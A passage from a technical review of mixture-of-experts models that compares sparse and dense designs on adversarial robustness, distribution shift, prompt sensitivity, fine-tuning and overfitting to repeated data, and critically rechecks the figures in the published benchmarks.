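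The 2022 theory covers smooth MoE models, which run every expert and weight the outputs. With top-k routing the output can jump, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists. If $p_i(x)$ is the weight of expert $i$, $f_i$ its output, $L_i$ its own Lipschitz constant and $s_i$ its row in the router's matrix, then

$$L \le \max_i L_i + \sup_x \left\lVert \sum_i p_i(x)\, f_i(x)\,\big(s_i - \bar{s}(x)\big) \right\rVert$$

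where $\bar{s}(x)$ is the weighted average of the rows. The first term measures how steep the experts are, and the second how much the output moves when the router shifts weight between them. For two experts with equal weights, the second term is a quarter of the difference between their outputs times the length of $s_1 - s_2$. It vanishes if they agree, as does the jump at a routing flip.

The first term can favour an MoE model. Suppose that the experts are linear and the inputs sent to different experts lie in perpendicular directions. A dense linear model needs a single weight vector that works for all these inputs, so if four experts each have a weight vector of length 1, the dense model's has length 2. In general, each of $E$ experts can be less steep than the dense model by a factor of $\sqrt{E}$. An attacker who perturbs the input can exploit the dense model's weights for every direction,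 but only one expert's weights in the MoE model, as long as the perturbation doesn't change the routing.

Sparsity's advantage under input noise disappears if different experts receive similar data, and it can even reverse. In the paper's example, two experts get opposite inputs with the same target answers. The best dense linear model then has weights of zero, so noise cannot change its output, but it has also learned nothing. A small Lipschitz constant is therefore useful only if the model is also accurate.

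### Attacks on image models

Puigcerver and colleagues also attacked real image models. An adversarial attack searches for a tiny change to an image's pixels, within a fixed limit, that makes the model give a wrong answer. The main attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the model's error.

A sparse image model that ran 2 of 32 experts per patch in every other block made fewer errors than its dense counterpart over a wide range of attack strengths, even after both had trained on attacked images. The sparse model already had a lower error on clean images, 17.8% against 19.3%, and used more computation, 12.4 billion operations per image against 8.9 billion. A larger dense model roughly matched the sparse model's accuracy but needed 17.9 billion operations per image.

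In the first MoE layer, the average overlap between the experts the router chose before and after the attack fell by up to about 20% under PGD and about 50% under a stronger attack called AutoPGD. The sparse model still kept its advantage, so Puigcerver and colleagues suggest that experts with nearly equal router scores give similar outputs. This could also explain the harmless flips between computing engines. Adding experts helped up to about 16 on the pre-training data, but after fine-tuning on the ImageNet photo collection, having more than two made little difference.

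Later work casts some doubt on how strong such attacks are. In *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) separately attacked the router and the experts of an image classifier with four experts, each a complete small network. The table shows the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Without an attack, the model scored 92.14%.

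| Attack method | Aimed at the whole model | Aimed at the experts | Aimed at the router |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 52.54% | 3.11% | 54.67% |
| AutoAttack | 14.25% | 2.95% | 55.20% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the experts are much more vulnerable than the router. In the first two columns, the attack on the whole model did far less damage than the attack on the experts. Both had the same pixel limit, so the best attack on the whole model should do at least as much damage. The router's shifting choices probably misled the search. Puigcerver and colleagues attacked the whole model and the router's load-balancing penalty, but not the experts alone, so their sparse model may have looked more robust than it was.

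Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images, raised accuracy under PGD to only 53.7%. Accuracy also dropped suddenly between the 80th and 90th passes through the data, which Zhang and colleagues trace to the router switching to an expert that hadn't become robust. Their fix also trains the expert with the second-highest score to give the same output on attacked and clean images. This raised accuracy under attack to 69.1% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 79.1% to 77.8%. Training the runner-up is an obvious idea for language models too, since the runner-up takes over after most flips.

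Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Experts*, put MoE layers into ResNets, an older kind of image network, and tested them on CIFAR-100. With ordinary training, the MoE layers improved robustness little or not at all. With adversarial training, a single MoE layer late in the network improved accuracy under attack without lowering it on clean images. The gain was largest with about eight experts and shrank with more, perhaps because each expert received too few images.

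One of the balancing penalties that Pavlitska and colleagues tested let the router collapse onto a few experts. Some of those experts, when used alone for every image, resisted attacks better than the full MoE model and beat the ordinary ResNet by up to 7.5 points. A network that always uses the same expert is dense, so the router was the weak part in these cases. The comparison somewhat overstates how robust the best experts are, because the researchers identified them by their scores under attack.

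The routing rule also matters. *Rethinking Sparse Mixture of Experts from a Unified Perspective* (2025) compared several rules in the same kind of vision transformer and found that the usual one, in which each token picks its experts, did poorly under all three attacks tested. Even among image models, therefore, MoEs can't be judged robust or fragile as a group.

### From images to text

An attacker can change every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see, but the smallest possible change to text replaces one token with another, whose vector may be far from the original's. A bound on how much the output changes per unit of input change is therefore of little use for predicting the effect of a typing error. It is more relevant to noise inside the network, such as rounding errors, where the changes are tiny.

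The models also differ. The image MoEs in these tests had 2 to 32 experts and answered with a single label, whereas language models write long answers in which one mistake can spoil the rest, and some have hundreds of experts per layer. Experts near a tie seem to agree often in language models too, since ordinary flips rarely change the output much, but the size of the robustness gain probably doesn't carry over.

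*CertMoE* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of proving that MoE language models are robust. It studies certificates, which guarantee that a model's answer will stay the same if an attacker changes up to a given number of words. It leaves out methods designed for images because their guarantees assume continuous pixel changes. The standard method for text hides random words in many copies of the input and takes a majority vote over the model's answers.

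On SST-2, attacks broke 33% to 39% of these certificates in three MoE models, though the method should fail at most 10% of the time. Wang and colleagues blame routing, because disturbing the input changed the chosen experts for more than half of all tokens in two of the models. Their method also requires the chosen experts to stay within a fixed pool. Attacks broke 0% to 9% of its certificates, but it issued them for only 38% to 64% of texts, compared with 89% to 94% for the earlier method.

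Routing may not cause these failures. A majority vote treats the model as a black box, so its guarantee holds even if routing selects different experts. However, the method estimates one of its constants from samples, and an error in that estimate could invalidate certificates for any model. Running the same attacks on a dense model would show how many of the failures are related to routing.

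## Benchmarks that compare sparse and dense models

Few benchmarks test sparse and dense language models on the same difficult text. The best known is *MoE-RBench* (2024), in which Chen and colleagues concluded that MoE models are significantly more robust than dense ones to adversarial text and distribution shift. The models they tested are small and old by current standards, but no newer benchmark seems to have repeated the design, and the published tables are detailed enough to check the conclusion.

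### The models and their partners

The benchmark covers three families of sparse models. Each model has a dense partner, usually with a similar number of active parameters.

| Sparse model | Experts run per layer | Active parameters | Dense partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch-Base | 1 of 32 | 220M | T5-base |
| MoLM-350M | 2 of 32 | 350M | Pythia-410M |
| MoLM-700M | 2 or 4 of 32 | 700M | Pythia-1.4B |
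| LlamaMoE-3B | 2 of 16 | 3B | OpenLlama-3B |
| LlamaMoE-3.5B | 4 of 16, or 2 of 8 | 3.5B | OpenLlama-3B |

Switch and T5 are the most closely matched sparse and dense pair. They share training data and do the same amount of computation, and Switch replaces the feed-forward part with experts only in every other block. MoLM and Pythia were also trained on similar data, but MoLM makes attention sparse too, running only a few of 16 attention modules per token.

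LlamaMoE and OpenLlama-3B are the worst-matched pair. LlamaMoE's developers split the dense Llama 2 7B into experts and trained the result further, whereas OpenLlama-3B is a separate model less than half the size of Llama 2 7B. Any robustness that LlamaMoE got from Llama 2 7B therefore counts as a benefit of sparsity. Llama 2 7B would have been the obvious dense model to compare with LlamaMoE, but the benchmark doesn't include it.

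All the sparse models also store more parameters than their partners, which is the usual drawback of matching on active parameters.

### Adversarial text

For the adversarial tests, Chen and colleagues used natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They fine-tuned each model on SNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs for this task, then tested it on ordinary SNLI and on SNLI-hard, which leaves out the examples that a model can solve from superficial cues.

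They then trained the models on a mixture of SNLI and ANLI. People wrote the ANLI examples over three rounds, looking for ones that strong models got wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | T5 | Switch | Pythia-410M | MoLM-350M | OpenLlama-3B | LlamaMoE-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | 90.95 | 92.01 | 89.17 | 90.43 | 93.14 | 92.44 |
| SNLI-hard | 80.20 | 82.40 | 77.44 | 81.15 | 83.33 | 83.73 |
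| SNLI, after training on both | 90.07 | 91.08 | 87.81 | 89.07 | 92.16 | 92.35 |
| ANLI, after training on both | 48.26 | 50.36 | 45.48 | 48.10 | 55.26 | 57.21 |

The sparse models lead by 2.1, 2.6 and 2.0 points on ANLI, but by only 1.0, 1.3 and 0.2 points on SNLI after the same training. Chen and colleagues argue that extra parameters can't be the whole explanation, since those should help on both tests.

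The argument depends on measuring improvement in percentage points, but a model that is already 90% accurate has less room to improve than one at 48%. Switch made 10% fewer errors than T5 on SNLI but only 4% fewer on ANLI, the adversarial test. MoLM made 10% fewer errors than Pythia on SNLI and 5% fewer on ANLI. Only LlamaMoE had a larger reduction on ANLI (4%, against 2% on SNLI), and it was the least closely matched to its dense counterpart.

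SNLI-hard is better evidence in favor of the sparse models. It comes from the same test set as SNLI, so the drop in score from SNLI to SNLI-hard is meaningful. The sparse model's drop was 1.1 to 2.5 points smaller in all three pairs.

MoLM-350M also beat Pythia-1.4B, a dense model with four times as many active parameters, 48.1% to 47.4% on ANLI and 81.2% to 78.3% on SNLI-hard. But MoLM-350M runs 2 of its 32 experts and 2 of its 16 attention modules, so it must store a few billion parameters, more than Pythia-1.4B does.

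### Ten restyled versions of SST-2

To test distribution shift, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the film reviews of SST-2 and tested them on ten rewritten versions of the same reviews. Two versions change individual words, one of them by substituting Shakespearean vocabulary. The other eight paraphrase whole sentences in the style of tweets, Shakespeare, the Bible or poetry, each at two strengths.

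They emphasise accuracy on the restyled text, where the sparse models led. The table instead reports accuracy on ordinary text minus average accuracy over the ten versions.

| Dense and sparse model | Ordinary text | Restyled text | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5 / Switch | 93.8 / 94.5 | 88.8 / 90.2 | 5.0 / 4.3 |
| Pythia-410M / MoLM-350M | 92.4 / 94.4 | 87.0 / 89.4 | 5.4 / 5.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B / MoLM-700M (4 experts) | 95.1 / 95.5 | 89.0 / 89.7 | 6.1 / 5.8 |
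| OpenLlama-3B / LlamaMoE-3B | 96.8 / 96.6 | 90.8 / 91.1 | 6.0 / 5.5 |

The sparse model lost less accuracy in every pair, but the difference was never more than 0.75 points. If the tests used SST-2's standard evaluation set of 872 sentences, 0.75 points is six or seven sentences per version, and the 0.4-point gap between Pythia-410M and MoLM-350M is about three. The results have no error bars, and the ten versions rewrite the same reviews, so they aren't ten independent tests.

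Some of the paper's summary figures are larger than its table supports. The paper puts the average lead of Switch and MoLM-350M on restyled text at 2.35 points, but the table gives 1.92, a figure that also appears elsewhere in the paper. It also describes MoLM-350M's lead over Pythia on restyled text as about 1.7 times its lead on ordinary text, but the table gives 2.4 points against 2.0, or 1.2 times.

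### Training settings that changed the result

A third set of tests comes from BOSS, a collection of shifted datasets. For each of three tasks, a model is trained on one dataset and tested on three others from different sources. Chen and colleagues used the inference task to find out which training settings matter for sparse models.

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Expert dropout applies a separate rate inside the experts. The table shows percentage accuracy on the three shifted inference datasets, with dropout elsewhere in the network held at 0.1.

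| Expert dropout | Switch, router frozen | Switch, router trained | MoLM-350M, router frozen | MoLM-350M, router trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 49.43 | 49.63 | 44.21 | 45.16 |
| 0.2 | 52.15 | 51.54 | 45.55 | 46.69 |
| 0.3 | 51.70 | 51.75 | 46.39 | 46.39 |
| 0.4 | 50.04 | 51.37 | 46.47 | 46.47 |

More dropout helped by up to 2.7 points, while accuracy on the training dataset's own test set changed by less than one point. (MoLM's figures at 0.3 and 0.4 are identical to two decimal places with and without a frozen router, probably because of a copying error.) Alternating between training the router and training the rest of the model didn't help, and it lowered MoLM's ordinary accuracy by more than two points.

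The load-balancing penalty had a similar effect. MoLM scored 45.16% on the shifted datasets without it, 47.31% with a weight of 0.001 and 46.08% with a weight of 0.01. Switch also did slightly better at 0.001 than at 0.01 (50.41% against 49.99%). Chen and colleagues didn't measure the quality of individual experts, but they suggest that spreading tokens evenly makes every expert capable of handling some of the work, which fits the earlier account of undertrained experts.

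These settings can determine which design scores higher. On the same shifted datasets, the dense models T5 and Pythia scored 48.8% and 46.5%. With expert dropout at 0.1, Switch leads T5 by less than a point and MoLM trails Pythia. The headline comparison instead gives Switch 52.2%, a lead of 3.4 points over T5. That score matches the best of Switch's eight dropout settings, and Chen and colleagues describe no similar search for the dense models. Choosing a setting by its score on the shifted data also uses information that a developer wouldn't have before deployment.

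Even after this tuning, the drop from ordinary to shifted data is about the same for both designs:

| Task | T5 | Switch | Pythia-410M | MoLM-350M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference | 36.6 | 36.5 | 36.6 | 38.0 |
| Sentiment | 28.4 | 27.7 | 30.3 | 30.5 |
| Toxic comments | 19.2 | 18.4 | 18.9 | 17.9 |
| Average drop | 28.1 | 27.5 | 28.6 | 28.8 |

The sparse models are more accurate than the dense models on all the shifted data tested, by 0.3 to 4.2 points, but they are also more accurate on the ordinary data, by 1.7 to 3.5 points. These results are little evidence that routing makes a model more robust to the shift itself.

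### Does routing explain the lead?

Chen and colleagues counted how many tokens each expert in MoLM-350M received from the original film reviews and from the restyled ones, and added up the differences in each layer. The total was 26 in the first layer, 1,058 in the ninth and 18 in the last. They think the first and last layers extract and decode the core meaning, while the flexible middle layers send unfamiliar text to different experts, which a dense model cannot do.

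Routing changed when the words changed, as expected, but the results don't show that this helped. Routing differed more on the stronger paraphrases, and MoLM's accuracy was lower on those (88.2% on average, against 89.7% on the weaker ones). The same pattern would appear if the routing changes reduced accuracy. A better check would compare how much routing changed for reviews the model still classified correctly and for those it got wrong.

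*Not Eliminate but Aggregate* (Honda, Oka and colleagues, 2024) directly tests whether a learned router copes with shifted data, although in a much simpler model. The researchers attached 10 or 15 experts to the end of BERT, an older dense model, and trained a router to weight their predictions. Every expert runs on every input, so this isn't a sparse MoE model.

Some benchmarks test whether models rely on shortcuts, patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. In MNLI, an inference dataset, when two sentences share many words, the second usually follows from the first. A model that learns this pattern fails on HANS, a test set of pairs for which the pattern is false. QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, has a similar flaw, which PAWS tests for. FEVER asks whether evidence supports a claim, but certain phrases in its claims predict the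 answer on their own.

Besides the router's weights, Honda and colleagues tried two rules that ignore the router. One weights all the experts equally. The other is deliberately pessimistic. It scores each possible answer by the lowest probability any expert gives it, then picks the answer with the highest score.

Suppose one expert gives "follows", "neither" and "contradicts" probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. If the router puts 80% of the weight on the first expert, the model answers "follows". The pessimistic rule takes each answer's lowest probability, which gives 0.05, 0.15 and 0.05, and picks the answer with the highest of these, "neither".

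| Test | BERT | Learned router | Equal weights | Pessimistic rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI, ordinary | 84.4 | 84.4 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| HANS, shifted | 55.2 | 59.4 | 63.6 | 67.2 |
| QQP, ordinary | 91.5 | 91.4 | 89.1 | 83.8 |
| PAWS, shifted | 36.7 | 34.9 | 47.0 | 55.7 |
| FEVER, ordinary | 86.7 | 87.0 | 87.6 | 85.3 |
| FEVER Symmetric v1, shifted | 58.5 | 58.9 | 62.2 | 61.8 |

The experts and router together barely improved on plain BERT, and did slightly worse on PAWS. Their 4-point gain on HANS is about the size of the variation between runs. Overriding the router improved every score on the shifted data. So the experts had learned something useful for that data, but the router, trained on the ordinary data, gave it too little weight.

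The pessimistic rule lowers accuracy by up to 7.6 points on ordinary data, and 55.7% on PAWS is still poor for a task with two possible answers. A sparse language model couldn't easily use either rule, because both rules require running every expert.

Honda and colleagues also found a possible warning signal for distribution shift. They measured how similar the router's weights were across inputs, from 0 (different inputs go to different experts) to 1 (all go to the same ones). The average was 0.017 on ordinary MNLI data and 0.633 on HANS. It also rose on PAWS but fell slightly under shift on FEVER, so a system that flagged only increases would have missed that case. HANS sentences also follow a few patterns, which may partly explain why they are routed similarly.

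### Safety and truthfulness

To compare safety, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the MoLM and LlamaMoE models and their dense counterparts on general instructions, after removing examples related to safety. They sent the models 412 harmful or controversial requests and had three automatic systems score the replies. The sparse and dense models scored about equally, and the sparse model's advantage was clearest in the smallest pair. Adding 500 examples of refusals to the training data reduced harmful replies in both designs, and by more in the sparse models. Both results come from fine-tuning small models, so they provide little evidence about systems that developers have trained heavily to refuse.

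Two question-answering tests gave opposite results. Natural Questions asks for facts, and TruthfulQA asks questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. The table shows the first two of TruthfulQA's three multiple-choice scores.

| Model | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA, first score | TruthfulQA, second score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-410M (dense) | 1.77 | 23.38 | 38.89 |
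| MoLM-350M | 3.74 | 21.54 | 37.12 |
| Pythia-1.4B (dense) | 2.99 | 22.15 | 38.10 |
| MoLM-700M, 4 experts | 5.48 | 22.28 | 37.82 |
| MoLM-700M, 2 experts | 7.01 | 20.32 | 35.00 |
| OpenLlama-3B (dense) | 16.09 | 23.13 | 35.63 |
| LlamaMoE-3B | 17.09 | 25.09 | 38.38 |
| LlamaMoE-3.5B, 2 of 8 experts | 19.28 | 23.13 | 34.23 |
| LlamaMoE-3.5B, 4 of 16 experts | 19.92 | 24.24 | 37.42 |

Every sparse model beat its dense partner on Natural Questions, probably because it has more parameters and so stores more facts. On TruthfulQA, the dense models won 10 of the 18 comparisons across the three scores and tied one. But every model got between 20% and 25% on the first score, which is probably close to what guessing would give. A decoding method that favours words that a model's later layers rate as more likely than its earlier layers do raised all the scores and reversed most of the dense models'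 wins.

### Comparing designs with each other

In *Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2025) examine which MoE design is best for reasoning, efficiency and safety. Their benchmark, MoE-Bench, mainly compares MoE models with one another and doesn't test them on disturbed or shifted text, but it helps check how much the design choices matter.

The pretraining experiments varied the number of experts, the use of shared experts and the routing rule. Expert choice reverses the usual top-k rule, so that each expert picks the highest-scoring tokens in the batch. It beat the usual rule in all four set-ups, by 0.8 to 1.4 points averaged over six reasoning tests. It would also make a token's route depend on the rest of its batch, which is the problem that capacity limits caused.

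However, the models in these comparisons had hardly learned to reason. Their averages were about 36% to 38%, while guessing would score 33%. On ARC-Challenge, which typically has four options per question, they scored 16% to 20%, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. According to the abstract, token-level routing improves reasoning, but in three of the four set-ups, sending all the tokens of a word to the same experts did slightly better than the usual token-level routing. One average, 26.37%, is wrong because a score of about 58% was included as 0.58.

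The fine-tuning experiments used two already trained models, OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE 16B. Qiu and colleagues recommend training all parameters for the first half of fine-tuning and freezing the router for the second half. On OLMoE, this gave the most truthful and least harmful answers and the best reasoning score, 65.35% against 65.16% for ordinary fine-tuning. On DeepSeekMoE, it scored 64.90%, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning at 64.97%. All nine strategies tested on OLMoE scored within 0.6 points of each other, and three rows that report different router learning rates have exactly the same figures as three freezing strategies. The recommendation may be sound, but a 0.19-point lead on OLMoE is weak evidence for it.

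Two of the efficiency measurements relate more directly to reliability. Random routing lowered accuracy by about 31 points on OLMoE and 30 on DeepSeekMoE, which agrees with the earlier results from shuffling the router's scores. Removing the least-used expert from every layer lowered OLMoE's accuracy by 3.6 to 5.5 points, depending on the fine-tuning strategy, but barely lowered DeepSeekMoE's. DeepSeekMoE's shared experts might compensate for the removed ones, though nobody has tested this.

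### Comparisons on newer models

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared current MoE models with matched dense models on perturbed or shifted text and reported the drop in accuracy. The closest is *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested how sensitive 50 open models, ten of them MoE, are to prompt formatting. It concluded that MoE models are generally more sensitive, the opposite of what *MoE-RBench* would suggest.

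They put each multiple-choice question into five templates that differ only in details such as "Answer:" and "ANSWER::". They didn't score the answers. They broke down the model's confidence in the right answer into the contributions of particular combinations of words, called interactions, and measured how far each contribution changed between two templates:

$$\frac{|I_1 - I_2|}{\left(|I_1| + |I_2|\right)/2}$$

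Here $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the contributions of the same combination under the two templates. The result is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the contribution vanishes or reverses sign. For a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the contribution of the combination of "lay" and "eggs" changed from 0.624 to 0.608, which gives 0.03. The contribution of the combination of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" changed from 0.518 to −0.059, which gives 2. A model's score is the average over its strong interactions, so a lower score means a steadier model.

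The 50 models range from 1.268 to 1.752. The table picks out pairs that are as comparable as the list allows.

| MoE model | Score | Dense model | Score | What roughly matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, instruction-tuned | 1.580 | Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 1.484 | Active parameters |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, instruction-tuned | 1.580 | Qwen3-32B, instruction-tuned | 1.406 | Total parameters |
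| OLMoE, base | 1.711 | OLMo-1B, base | 1.632 | Active parameters |
| OLMoE, base | 1.711 | OLMo-7B, base | 1.699 | Total parameters |
| OLMoE, instruction-tuned | 1.723 | OLMo-2-1B, instruction-tuned | 1.739 | Active parameters |
| Mixtral 8x7B, instruction-tuned | 1.631 | Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 1.631 | Developer only |
| LlamaMoE-3.5B, instruction-tuned | 1.735 | Llama 2 7B Chat | 1.691 | Parent model |

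The dense model is steadier in five of the seven rows. The last row compares a sparse model with the dense model it came from, a comparison *MoE-RBench* left out. The sparse model is slightly less steady there, but the two models' fine-tuning also differed.

Qin and colleagues attribute the instability to routing, since a changed template may send tokens to different experts, but they didn't record which experts ran. An unstable interaction also doesn't have to change the answer. In their examples, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions were unstable even when the model gave the same answer under both templates. Across all 50 models, worse scores went with less consistent answers. Still, an MoE model could reach the same answer by a different internal route more often than a dense model does, which would fit the finding that most routing flips are harmless. The results of the study and *MoE-RBench*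 can therefore both be right.

Five of six MoE models were more sensitive to changes in capitalization than to extra punctuation, while nine of ten dense models were more sensitive to extra punctuation. The differences were small, mostly under 0.05.

Other recent comparisons of the two designs measure something other than robustness to altered text:

- **Calibration.** Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared 80 models and suggest that MoE models may judge their own uncertainty better. Their evidence comes from the Qwen3 family, where Qwen3-30B-A3B was better calibrated than the dense Qwen3-32B when they judged confidence by hedging words such as "probably". They say the trend needs more validation.
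- **Resistance to jailbreaks.** The three safest models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) are all MoE: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. They are also all reasoning models, and none has a matched dense partner, so the ranking may reflect their training.
- **Software vulnerabilities.** In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), the dense and MoE versions of Qwen 3.5 each solved 1 of 12 runs and those of Qwen 3.6 each solved 4 of 12. The MoE versions were five to seven times faster.

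A proper comparison could use existing models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the dense and MoE models in that family share the same basic architecture. Qwen3-30B-A3B could therefore be tested on the same misspelled, restyled and unfamiliar text as the dense 4B model, which has a similar number of active parameters, and the dense 32B model, which has a similar total number. *Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers* (2026) shows that such a design is practical. Across three model families, it uses the same method to train MoE and dense models with matched active parameters to find relevant documents.

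Comparisons of sparse and dense models can give different results for different pairs of models. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior—and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) compared Qwen3.5 models on the quality of their emotional support, leaving out conversations in which either model had leaked its hidden reasoning. The MoE model with 10B active parameters beat the dense 9B model on all nine measures. At the next size up, the MoE model with 17B active parameters lost to the dense 27B model on four measures and tied on five.

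## Fine-tuning, new domains and repeated data

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model before releasing it, which means they train it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task or subject. In 2021, fine-tuning looked like a weakness of MoE models.

### The early results

*Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues, 2021) compared dense and MoE models that were each trained on 300 billion tokens and paired by roughly equal training computation. The MoE models ran 2 of 512 experts in every other layer. They predicted text better than the dense models, but the advantage shrank on unfamiliar text. On text like the training data, an MoE model could match a dense model trained with 8 to 16 times as much computation. On the Pile, a collection of 22 varied sources, the factor was only 2 to 4.

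Fine-tuning reversed the order. The table gives accuracy in percent for the largest fine-tuned pair, a dense model with 1.3B parameters and an MoE model with 207B total parameters.

| Task | Dense, before | Dense, after | MoE, before | MoE, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | 58.4 | 74.1 | 70.5 | 42.2 |
| WinoGrande | 58.1 | 67.4 | 60.9 | 50.4 |
| PIQA | 74.6 | 71.2 | 78.2 | 68.3 |
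| OpenBookQA | 49.4 | 67.4 | 50.8 | 51.0 |
| BoolQ | 58.7 | 79.6 | 54.2 | 77.5 |

After fine-tuning, the dense model scored higher than the MoE model on these five tasks and on the other three tested. The fine-tuned MoE model scored at about chance (50%) on WinoGrande. Its HellaSwag score fell by 28 points after fine-tuning on HellaSwag's own examples, which looks more like damage from fine-tuning than a lack of capacity. Artetxe and colleagues used the dense models' recipe for both designs and suggested that MoE models might do better if only some of their parameters were trained.

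Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, found a milder version of the problem. They tested dozens of changes to a dense model with 223M parameters. Switch Transformer, with five times the parameters and about the same computation, reached the lowest pretraining loss (1.758) and beat the plain dense model on all three fine-tuned tasks. A dense model with the SwiGLU activation function had a higher pretraining loss (1.789) but scored slightly better than Switch on language understanding (76.0 against 75.4) and summarisation (18.2 against 18.0). Switch scored higher on WebQuestions, which tests recall of facts (26.2 against 24.3).

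Gaps this small, from one full run per model, are weak evidence on their own, but *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) describes the same pattern in another comparison from 2021. Among models with equal pretraining perplexity, sparse models did worse than dense models after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks and better on tasks that depend on knowledge.

### What later work found

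Much of the early gap probably came from unsuitable settings. According to the same review, the best learning rate and batch size for fine-tuning can differ greatly between dense and sparse models, so settings tuned on dense models can hide a sparse model's advantage. Extreme sparsity also seems to hurt fine-tuning. One model with 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts used only as much computation as a dense 2B model, while the model that fine-tuned best had 128 experts and used as much computation as a dense 11B model.

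*ST-MoE* (2022) treats the gap as a problem of generalisation. Among other remedies, it proposes fine-tuning only some of the parameters and using separate recipes for sparse and dense models. The survey *Efficient Large Language Models* (2023) cites a later finding that MoE models gain more than dense ones from instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses. The fine-tuned sparse models in *MoE-RBench* also mostly beat their dense counterparts.

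Mismatches between pretraining loss and later scores also occur outside MoE models. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) cites several studies in which pretraining perplexity did not reliably predict later accuracy across architectures.

### Overfitting to repeated data

Fine-tuning often makes several passes over a small dataset. Pretraining increasingly repeats data too, because developers are running short of new text. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (September 2026), Jha, Li and colleagues tested how repeated data affects the two designs.

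The dense and MoE models had 80M, 200M and 1B active parameters, and up to 8.5B total. Each model processed about 20 tokens per active parameter. That total stayed fixed as the amount of unique text was reduced, so the models went through the text from once to more than a thousand times. The table shows the 80M models. The MoE version runs 4 of 64 experts and has 244M total parameters. Held-out loss is the average over 11 collections of text that the models hadn't trained on, from five runs each.

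| Passes | Unique tokens | Dense, training loss | Dense, held-out loss | MoE, training loss | MoE, held-out loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.6B | 4.57 | 4.81 | 4.26 | 4.46 |
| 32 | 50M | 4.27 | 5.48 | 3.17 | 6.32 |

With no repeated data, the MoE model's held-out loss was 0.35 lower than the dense model's. After 32 passes over the same data it was 0.84 higher, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 560, against 240 for the dense model. The MoE model's training loss was much lower, so it had memorised more of the text and learned less that applies to new text. About eight passes did dense models little harm, while MoE models began to get worse at four but still did better than dense models until 16.

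Damage from repeated data increased with total parameters. A dense 200M model deteriorated at a rate between those of two MoE models with 158M and 244M total parameters, although both had only 80M active. The pattern was similar for web pages, code, scientific papers and encyclopedia text, and for a training run four times as long. If it also holds for models with trillions of parameters, they might deteriorate after fewer passes, but the experiments used far smaller models. The models also answered test questions little better than chance, so the evidence is about loss rather than accuracy.

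Developers usually repeat only their scarcer sources. Jha and colleagues found that mixing in fresh web text reduced the harm from repeating scientific papers but not from repeating code, perhaps because code is less similar to web text.

### Fixed routes or specialised experts?

The proposed explanation starts with the router, which soon sends most tokens to the same top-scoring expert each time. Jha and colleagues saved each model every 200 steps and counted the tokens whose top-scoring expert had not changed since the previous save. The share was about 2% at the first check, which is chance for 64 experts. It was 60% at the next check, a tenth of the way through training, and above 95% by the end. Each expert therefore trains on nearly the same tokens in every pass. In the 32-pass run above, an expert that gets an equal share receives about 3 million of the 50 million unique tokens, while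 a dense model's feed-forward network receives all 50 million.

The gains from StableMoE showed that stable routing is not harmful in itself, and it doesn't seem to be the main cause of the overfitting. Adding random noise to the router's input during training made no clear difference to the overfitting, whereas dropout greatly reduced it. Jha and colleagues conclude that the main problem is what each expert learns. Their paper contradicts itself on whether dropout made routing more or less stable.

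Researchers switched off one expert at a time and measured how much the loss rose. Training for 32 passes over the data instead of one multiplied the typical rise by 1.1 in a model with 16 experts and by 2.3 in a model with 128. Repetition makes each expert harder to replace, which suggests that a chip failure would also do more harm to a model trained on heavily repeated text. Dropout reduced this dependence on single experts.

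Expert dropout worked about as well as ordinary dropout, as did randomly blanking the output of a single expert or the whole layer. With strong settings, MoE models beat dense ones even after 64 passes over the data, but none of the methods matched training on unique text. Heavy dropout made models worse when there was little repetition, while blanking outputs did less harm. Weight decay and limits on the size of updates had almost no effect. *MoE-RBench* also reports gains from expert dropout.

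### How updating an expert changes later routes

Fine-tuning can also change routing in a model whose router stays frozen, as reinforcement learning does. When training updates an expert, the output of its layer changes, and so does the vector that reaches the next router. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, work out the effect. If the scores at a later router change by small amounts $\delta s_i$, the routing weight $g_i$ of expert $i$ changes by approximately

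$$\delta g_i \approx g_i\Big(\delta s_i - \sum_j g_j\,\delta s_j\Big)$$

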